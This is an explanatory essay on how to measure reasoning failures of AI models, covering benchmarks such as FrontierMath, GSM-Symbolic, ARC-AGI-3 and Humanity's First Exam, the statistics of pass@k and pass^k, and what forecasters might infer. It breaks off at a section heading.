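# Reasoning failures of current AI systems: how to measure them and what forecasters should infer

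## What a reasoning failure is and why a forecaster might care

A reasoning failure is a wrong answer or action by an AI system on a task for which it had the necessary information and has shown related skills. For example, a model that can prove theorems but miscounts the mugs in a photograph has failed at reasoning, because the photograph contained everything it needed to answer correctly. This definition includes errors of perception as well as logic, but excludes failures caused by missing information, such as being unable to give a stranger's telephone number. Engineers study reasoning failures to decide which work an AI system can do without supervision, while forecasters use them as evidence about what later systems will be able to do.

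Results from 2026 show how wide the gap between AI's successes and failures can be. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet known in English as QbitAI, puts the best score on Tier 4, the most difficult part, at about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98%.

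Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains elementary questions that leading models still sometimes miss. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best performer, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, did not get every question right every time.

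### Models, runs and items

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher values, it picks less probable tokens more often.

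A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Whether it amounts to reasoning in the human sense is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of such models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, and how reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterwards. The definition of a reasoning failure does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because it concerns the answer and not the process behind it.

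Chance affects every token a model produces, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A single different token early in a chain of thought can lead the model to use a different method. Setting the temperature to zero removes most but not all of this variation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated questions word for word at temperature zero and found that two attempts differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. They attribute the difference to irregularities in the systems that run the models. One attempt is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves on a question. The basic unit of measurement is the run, which is one independent attempt by a model at one task.

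The other unit is the item, which is one question or task in a benchmark. A Tier 4 item consists of a problem and the type of answer required, often an integer or a symbolic expression. The model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer scores one point. A wrong answer scores zero, as does a run that reaches the limit of one million tokens without an answer. These conditions are part of any result, because a model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that misunderstands the problem.

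An item is also only one way of wording a question. Faghih and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", which ask the same thing. A variant of an item requires the same reasoning but changes surface details, such as the wording or the objects mentioned. An item and its variants form a family.

### Three explanations of a wrong answer

When a model gets a question wrong, it may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it inconsistently, or the test may be flawed. All three have happened on FrontierMath.

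Running a model repeatedly on the same problems can give evidence that it lacks the ability to solve some of them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes an October 2025 experiment in which an Epoch researcher ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once grew more slowly with each run and seemed to level off below 50%. Including all recorded runs of other models raised the share to 57%. The researcher guessed that even unlimited runs of all the models would solve less than 70%, which would make further attempts at the remaining problems useless. This result applied only to the models available at the time, and less than a year later Astra solved nearly all of the hardest tier, so a claim that AI lacks an ability needs to specify the model and the budget.

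Inconsistency shows up as disagreement between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on the earlier version of the tier. The model solved six of 48 problems in each run. It solved four problems in both runs and four more in only one. If the model always or never solved each problem, the overlap would have been six. If it had a one-in-eight chance of solving every problem, the expected overlap would have been less than one. The actual overlap of four is nearer to the first case. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the two runs used different harnesses (the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions). One run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch's own setup, which may account for some of the disagreement.

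Even prestigious benchmarks can contain many errors. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grading program had mishandled a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem. After a re-grade of old answers, the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists GPT-5.2 Pro among the models that had answered it correctly. Epoch made a larger correction after OpenAI noticed more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected. Two AI models flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them. The revised version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that an estimate of reliability is only as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it.

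Repeated runs help separate these explanations. If a model solves an item in some runs and misses it in others, the likely cause is inconsistency, provided that a lucky guess is unlikely. If it misses the item every time, repetition cannot distinguish a missing ability from a wrong answer key, and somebody has to check the item. Right answers also need some scrutiny, because a grader that checks only the final answer would give a numerical shortcut and a full solution the same credit if both reached it. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told Epoch's readers that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

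### Failure rates

A failure rate is the probability of failure over a stated set of tasks and repeated runs, under stated conditions. Let p₁ be the probability that a single run succeeds on the first task, p₂ the probability on the second, and so on up to pₙ. Then:

failure rate = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The formula can't be calculated until someone specifies the n tasks. On Tier 4, Astra's failure rate was about 2.4%, which would match one miss among the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and required a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra failed on about 97% of them. Few people would call failing to settle an open conjecture a lapse of reasoning, but the rate is calculated the same way, and neither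 figure is Astra's failure rate for mathematics as a whole.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the tasks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, Astra held the record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index for software engineering.

A list of successes cannot replace a defined set of tasks for measuring how often a system fails. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Without the number of attempts, ten successes are compatible with almost any failure rate.

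How to measure a model's reliability also depends on the job it does. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* uses an example from Blocksworld, a family of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems, so its estimated reliability as a planner was 0.40. One number is not enough when GPT-4 judges whether a plan is valid, because it can accept a bad plan or reject a good one, and the two errors can have very different consequences.

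### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers usually report success rather than failure, using three measures. Pass@1 is the average probability that a single run succeeds, so it equals one minus the failure rate. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds on a given task with probability p, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The benchmark's pass@k and pass^k are the averages of these values over its tasks.

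Two imaginary systems show how much pass@1 can leave out. System A always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 10. System B solves every one of the 100 tasks 90% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.90, and they part as soon as k rises above 1:

| Runs (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
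| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | above 0.9999 | 0.349 |

For system B, the entries at k = 4 are 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999 and 0.9⁴ = 0.656. System A's entries are the same for every k because the outcome of each task is certain. System A's failures are systematic, meaning that they recur on the same inputs, while system B's are random and vary between runs.

One run per task cannot distinguish the systems, because both would score about 90, but a second run can. System A would miss the same 10 tasks again, while system B would miss about 10 tasks in each run but only about one in both. Faghih and colleagues point out that pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice pass@1, as the row for k = 2 illustrates. So if two systems have the same average, the one that scores higher when only one of two tries must succeed will score lower by the same amount when both must succeed.

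Real models also differ in this way, though less starkly. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores, asking each question in five different wordings instead of running one wording five times. In 53% of the pairs, the model that did better when at least one of the five answers had to be correct did worse when all five had to be.

Which measure matters depends on the use. A mathematician with a proof checker can let system B try four times and keep whatever passes, so pass@4 describes what she gets. Pass^4 is the relevant measure for a company that wants the same task done correctly four times in a row with nobody checking. System A is the better choice for that company if it knows in advance which 10 tasks A always fails. The same distinction applies to Tier 4, where every problem had been solved by some model in at least one run by September 2026,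 while Astra's own score remained 97.6%.

### What a forecaster might infer

A forecaster who wants to know when AI systems will do a certain kind of work unsupervised faces the same ambiguity about how systems improve over time. System A improves by gaining new abilities, and system B by becoming more consistent at what it can already do. These improvements may come at different speeds, but a chart of pass@1 shows only their combined effect.

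People who forecast AI progress take three broad positions on what failures mean. The first is that a failure on an easy question reveals a lasting limit of current methods, which rising scores on hard questions conceal. The second is that such failures are temporary and the trend in scores is enough to forecast from. Mathematics, for example, was once "strangely hard for LLMs", as thezvi recalls, but became one of their strengths. The third is that forecasters should estimate the failure rate, track it from model to model and include it in their forecasts, separating gains in consistency from gains in ability.

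## Using a familiar pattern where it does not fit

People who see mistakes on easy problems as a lasting limit of current methods often point to cases where a model applies a common solution to a problem that only looks common. For example, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. A few months earlier, systems built by Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this mixture of very high and very low skill.

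The error probably arises because most of Weeraman's question matches a common one, in which somebody has a short distance to cover and asks how to cover it. The usual answer is to walk, so a model trained to predict text gives that answer a high probability. Here that answer is wrong because the car has to be at the shop. That detail should shift the probability towards driving, but it seems to shift it too little. Once the model has written that walking is best, it goes on to list the benefits of fresh air. A language model has no list of solutions to look up, only learned tendencies to continue certain kinds of text in certain ways, although researchers often describe this error as retrieving a stored solution.

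### Changing one feature at a time

A single wrong answer cannot confirm this account, because the model might have misread the question or made a random slip. The way to test it is to write several versions of a problem that differ in one feature, and to choose them so that the familiar pattern and the correct reasoning give different answers in only one version. For Weeraman's question, four versions are enough. The correct answers are:

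| Errand | Shop 50 metres away | Shop 5 kilometres away |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a spare part | Walk | Drive |
| Bring the car in for repair | Drive | Drive |

A model that judges by distance alone gets three of the four cases in the table right and fails only when the car needs repair at the nearby shop. If a model fails only there, trouble with the vocabulary or with distances in general is unlikely to be the cause. The wrong answer itself is also evidence, because a model judging by distance would say "walk" and not something irrelevant. A benchmark made up mostly of ordinary errands would hide this weakness, since the model would score close to 100%.

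This kind of test works only if nothing else about the question changes. If the altered question is also longer, contains larger numbers or has become ambiguous, any of these could explain a drop in accuracy. The test also needs to be repeated on many variants, since one family of questions may be unusual.

### A small model with known training data

Outsiders cannot check which patterns are common in a commercial model's training data because the data are too large and too secret. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order.

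Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language with 17 tokens: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 tokens of a sentence describe the starting board, and each later token is the tile that moves. He generated a million random boards, solved them with a conventional algorithm, and trained the model to predict the next token in these solutions. The model uses the same architecture as ChatGPT but was trained on no other text.

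On 3,000 new random boards, the model played exactly the algorithm's moves 2,996 times, solved two boards by another route and failed on two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right response was a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

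The explanation is that easy boards are rare. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would contain about 0.3 such boards on average. Only three boards are solved or one move from solved, and the chance that any of them was a starting board in the training data is about one in 3.5 million.

The model's training had already included positions one move from the end, since every solution passes through one. The model plays the last move correctly when it has reached the position by its own moves, but goes wrong when the sentence starts with such a position. In training, a long series of moves almost always followed a starting board, and the model keeps making moves even when the puzzle is already finished.

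This experiment shows that imitation can produce a system that handles hard cases and fails easy ones, but it doesn't show that imitation causes any particular error in a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Bhatia's model was trained on one kind of task and cannot reason in words about whether a board is already solved. It learned only to copy another program's next move, without the further training that reasoning models receive. Its weakness would probably disappear if Bhatia added enough easy boards to the training set. Nobody outside the company that trained a frontier model can plot the model's accuracy against how often each kind of question appeared in training. Models from early 2025 also failed a sliding puzzle in Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, but they may have done so for different reasons.

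### GSM-Symbolic

With commercial models, researchers have to infer the mechanism from how the models respond to altered problems. The best-known attempt is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study of 25 language models. Its results are now out of date, but people still cite them as evidence about current systems.

The study started from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. GSM8K is public, so its questions may be in training data. The researchers turned 100 of its test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with placeholders, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 variants. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models answered at temperature zero.

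Most models did somewhat worse on the variants than on the original questions. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. The usual solution still fits these variants, so they do not test the mechanism described above. A drop suggests that a model had partly memorised the original questions, or that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

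A second set of questions, GSM-NoOp, tested the mechanism more directly by adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. A model would make this error if it followed the usual pattern in school problems, where a number after "but" is subtracted.

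GSM-NoOp adds an irrelevant clause to math questions. This lowered every model's accuracy, by more than 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, did not restore the stronger models' accuracy, although it helped some weaker models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

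### The statistical objections

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post published by the machine learning conference ICLR, called for error bars and hypothesis tests in work of this kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much a model's accuracy varied between sets of 100 variants. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an 80% chance of answering every question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 sets would beat the worst by about 18 points. Real questions differ in difficulty, which narrows the expected gap, but a gap of 15 points is not in itself a sign of fragile reasoning.

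Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the original models. The 50 variants of one template are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that finds the template hard will miss many of them. To allow for this, they fitted a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u

where p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u is the template's own level of difficulty. The number b measures the effect of being a variant. With b = −0.5, for example, a question that a model would answer correctly 90% of the time falls to about 85%. They estimated b again and again on random resamples of the templates to find out how uncertain it was.

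Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, half of the significant effects disappeared. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under each of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution. A non-significant result does not rule out a drop, especially with only 100 original questions for comparison. But the plain variants no longer support a general conclusion about whether language models can reason.

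These objections do not apply to the much larger drops on GSM-NoOp, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their study. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write an irrelevant clause for each of 945 arithmetic problems. It tested GPT-4o from the original study and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024.

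They then asked GPT-5.5 which clauses were truly irrelevant, and it accepted only 117. It rejected one in which a reviewer later confirmed that three of a basketball player's baskets were two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could easily change the total. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o recovered along with the newer models, so the recovery came from the cleaner questions rather than from two years of progress.

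The paper infers that the models had reasonably guessed that any number in a question serves a purpose. This probably explains much of the original drop, but the filter has a weakness. GPT-5.5 may be more likely to call a clause ambiguous if it tends to mislead language models, and the filter would then remove the questions that reveal the error. Another AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but human judges would settle the matter better. With 117 questions, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points. It does show that clearly irrelevant clauses no longer cause the collapse that made GSM-Symbolic famous, but it is much weaker evidence that models now ignore every misleading detail.

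### Unfamiliar games and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games. Unlike school arithmetic problems, the games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. At least two people without special training have solved each game. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model can complete a level and still score close to zero.

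ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is an examination of 160 recorded attempts by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation wrote down a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. It found three patterns of error:

- **Noticing an effect without finding the rule.** In a game with the code name cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by step 4 that one control rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen that another poured paint. It never combined the two by turning the container the right way and then pouring, which was how to copy the target picture. This was the most common pattern.
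- **Mistaking the game for a known one.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes it describing a screen "with bricks at the top and a paddle".
- **Winning a level without learning how the game works.** A model completed the first level by luck, or with only part of the rules, and carried a wrong theory into the second.

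The second pattern is the clearest case of using a familiar solution where it does not fit, but Opus 4.7's attempt at ka59 shows that the familiar solution can also come from the game itself. The first level has two characters and two targets, which Opus identified correctly. After trying a click, it wrongly concluded that clicking teleports the active character. The level was easy enough that Opus still completed it in 37 actions. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus kept its theory, which had become "click each target to fill it", and it continued clicking and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game. GPT-5.5 did better at first because it realised the player could switch to the second character, but it never settled on a plan that used this.

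These cases are weaker evidence than a controlled test because ARC Prize did not change one feature of a game while holding the others fixed, and it did not report how often each pattern occurred. GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning in the official runs, which produced the 0.43% score. ARC Prize instead analysed separate runs in which it encouraged the model to describe its thinking.

### What the later scores say about the diagnosis

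Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly after this analysis. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in June that the new model saw objects and systems where Opus 4.7 had seen pictures, but that it still committed itself to a wrong sub-goal. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced a much larger jump in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* another in September. All the scores below come from the foundation's standard harness:

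| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 June 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which the press often compared, come from different tests.

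The harness matters because a model that keeps forgetting what it has worked out will look as if it cannot learn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes of forgetting. After each action, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

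So some of the failures that looked like poor reasoning were memory failures caused by the harness. Discarding the reasoning might also help explain how guesses become beliefs. If a model can see that it clicked but not why it was unsure, it may mistake a tentative theory for an established one. OpenAI's experiment used neither of the two models in the original analysis, so this is speculation about them, and how much of their failure came from lost memory is unknown.

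Forgetting cannot explain the whole pattern, because scores on the standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% within months. The newer models were better at finding the rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning and that the model translated games into algebra. Astra kept notes in a compact code that recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should come next. ARC Prize also found that once frontier models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people. Before the benchmark's release, it had expected that models might need many more actions than people even in games they could complete. The finding suggests instead that the main difficulty is working out the rules.

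The two explanations also overlap, since a model that writes good notes loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. Low effort may have scored worse than no reasoning because a little private reasoning takes the place of visible notes, and this harness keeps only the notes. On the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the reasoning, every setting scored at least 96.7%.

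ARC Prize's three patterns therefore fairly described how two models played under one setup, but poorly predicted what models would do six months later. The higher scores do not show that frontier models have stopped misapplying familiar patterns in general, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and developers have been able to study the public examples since March. A more direct test would change one rule in a game that Astra completes, leave the screen the same, and count how often Astra keeps playing by the old rule.

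## Getting the same easy question right only some of the time

Many failures on easy questions are inconsistent. The model answers correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, or it counts the mugs in one photograph correctly and miscounts them in another that is just as simple. A model that applies the wrong pattern to a question should instead get it wrong nearly every time. When failures are inconsistent, the model seems to have the ability the task requires, but nobody can predict whether its next answer will be right.

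### Separating runs from variants

Inconsistency can arise between runs or between variants. Between runs, the same prompt leads to different answers. Between variants, the model does well on one version of a task and badly on another that needs the same reasoning. Suppose a family has four variants and a model gives the right answer 75% of the time overall. At least two kinds of model fit this average:

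| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent between runs | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Inconsistent between variants | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The way to reduce the errors depends on their cause. If answers vary between runs of the same question, asking five times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 75% to about 90%. If the model consistently fails on variant 4, repeating that variant doesn't help, and somebody has to reword the question or give it to a person.

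Asking each variant once cannot tell the two models apart, because a single wrong answer could have either cause. The solution is to run every variant several times. Let pᵥ be the probability of success on variant v, and p̄ the average over the variants. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the results splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵥ(1 − pᵥ) + variance of the pᵥ

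The first term on the right measures inconsistency between runs, and the second measures inconsistency between variants. Both models in the table have a total of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which comes entirely from the first term for the first model and entirely from the second term for the second model.

With real data, luck makes the variants look more different than they are. For example, a model might answer four variants correctly in 6, 6, 5 and 3 of six runs. The run part is 0.117, which is the average of each variant's p(1 − p) multiplied by 6/5 because a small number of runs understates the spread. The four success rates have a sample variance of 0.056, but luck alone would produce about 0.117 / 6 = 0.019 of that. The remaining 0.036 is the variant part. About three quarters of this model's inconsistency is therefore between runs, although an estimate from one family is very rough.

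### Estimating pass^k

Estimates of the probability that all k runs succeed are too high on average if researchers use the obvious method of raising the share of successful runs to the power k. For example, a model with a 90% chance of success on each run has a true pass^4 of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If researchers repeated a six-run experiment many times and used this method each time, their estimates would average 0.723.

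An unbiased method uses the runs that have already happened. If y of n runs succeeded, then

estimate of pass^k = C(y, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With five successes in six runs, there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four runs, and C(5, 4) = 5 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 5/15. The two methods compare as follows for k = 4:

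| Successes in six runs | C(y, 4) / C(6, 4) | (y / 6)⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The method is unbiased because any four independent runs all succeed with probability p⁴, so the average over the 15 groups has the same expected value. For example, the 90% model gets six successes 53.1% of the time, five 35.4% of the time and four 9.8% of the time, which gives an expected value of 0.531 × 1 + 0.354 × 5/15 + 0.098 × 1/15 = 0.656, the same as 0.9⁴. The method needs at least k runs, and researchers average it over many items because it can give only a few different values for any one item.

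A similar formula estimates pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *關於自洽性與不確定性* (tingerwu, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese programming forum, takes it from OpenAI's Codex paper: 1 − C(n − y, k) / C(n, k). In the post's example, a model produces eight answers and two are correct, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The estimate of pass^4 from the same eight answers is zero, because no group of four can be all correct.

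### How Humanity's First Exam works

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched on 24 November 2026, tests for both kinds of inconsistency on tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on it, both frontier models and faster, cheaper ones.

The researchers began with social media posts of elementary mistakes by newly released models. The posts covered logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with false premises. A pilot set of 500 prompts showed that these areas were too broad, because one prompt often required several skills. The researchers therefore divided them into 23 narrower skills, wrote new prompts for each, and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed. Each prompt also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert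 knowledge, and a frontier model's failure on it had to look absurd. The 136 families of the final exam come from the 321 seed prompts that resulted.

The other three prompts in a family are variants of the seed that, according to Faisal, change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic the same. Each model attempted every prompt six times, with no system prompt, web search or code. Kelly and colleagues left out tools and multi-step tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not its harness.

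Faisal explains that the main score, family pass^4, requires a model to give four correct answers to each of the four prompts, or 16 in total. The published results rule out a weaker reading of the name, in which the model answers each prompt only once. The five best models all had a reported pass@1 of at least 96%, which could be as low as 95.5% before rounding, so each gave a wrong answer at most 4.5% of the time. Under the weaker rule, the chance of any error in four answers would be at most 4 × 4.5% = 18%, and all five models would have scored at least 82%, but one scored 80.5%.

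A family can also count fractionally toward the score. The best model scored 92.4%, or 125.7 of 136 families. Fractions like this arise when the score averages over the different ways of picking four runs from six, as the unbiased estimate does. For example, a family would count as one third if the model answered three of its four prompts correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five.

### The results

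The top five models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, to 92.4%. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with a pass@1 of 97.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues compare this score with family pass@4, which credits a model for solving a family at least once. The top five models scored 100% on family pass@4. The Family Reliability Gap, the difference between the two scores, ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model. Even the weakest model could therefore solve nearly every family at least once. This suggests that the models differ mainly in how consistently they use an ability, although one success in a family does not prove that a model can solve all four variants.

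Most of the press figures match the report, but the subheading of Faisal's article says the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That model, Astra, failed on 2.2% of single answers. The subheading's figure, 7.6% before rounding, is Astra's chance of making at least one mistake when it answers all four prompts in a family four times each.

People also get these easy questions wrong some of the time. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but Faisal reports that their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The best models did better than that. If the raters' errors were independent and spread evenly over the questions, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but 100% is still the wrong standard for comparing a model with a person. It may be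 the right standard for a company that wants to automate a task, since companies expect conventional software to read the same form correctly every time.

### Errors concentrated in a few families

If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, matching its pass@1, it would complete 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families without an error, or about 95 of the 136. Its actual score was equivalent to nearly 126 families. The other leading models also scored higher than this calculation predicts for them. It gives 52% to 72% for a pass@1 between 96% and 98%.

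The likely reason is that the errors are concentrated in a few families. Some families must be much harder for Astra than others, because differences between the variants within a family lower the score and so cannot explain why it is high. For example, a family with success rates of 100% and 80% on two prompts has an 80% chance of both being answered correctly, while one with 90% on each has an 81% chance.

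A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose Astra never failed in 126 families and gave a wrong answer 29% of the time in the other ten. Its pass@1 would be 97.9% and its family pass^4 would be 92.7%, both close to the real results. The real pattern is surely less tidy. The ten difficult families might each contain two very hard variants, which Astra gets wrong more than half the time, instead of four moderately hard ones. Success counts for each prompt could distinguish these possibilities, which the headline scores cannot do.

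Errors concentrated in a few families of questions are better for users than evenly spread ones, but only if users can tell that a new question belongs to a difficult family before the model answers it, which is hard when the question looks easy. Telling users that Astra is 97.8% reliable would mislead them, because that figure is too low for most families and much too high for a few.

### Failures of sight and failures of reasoning

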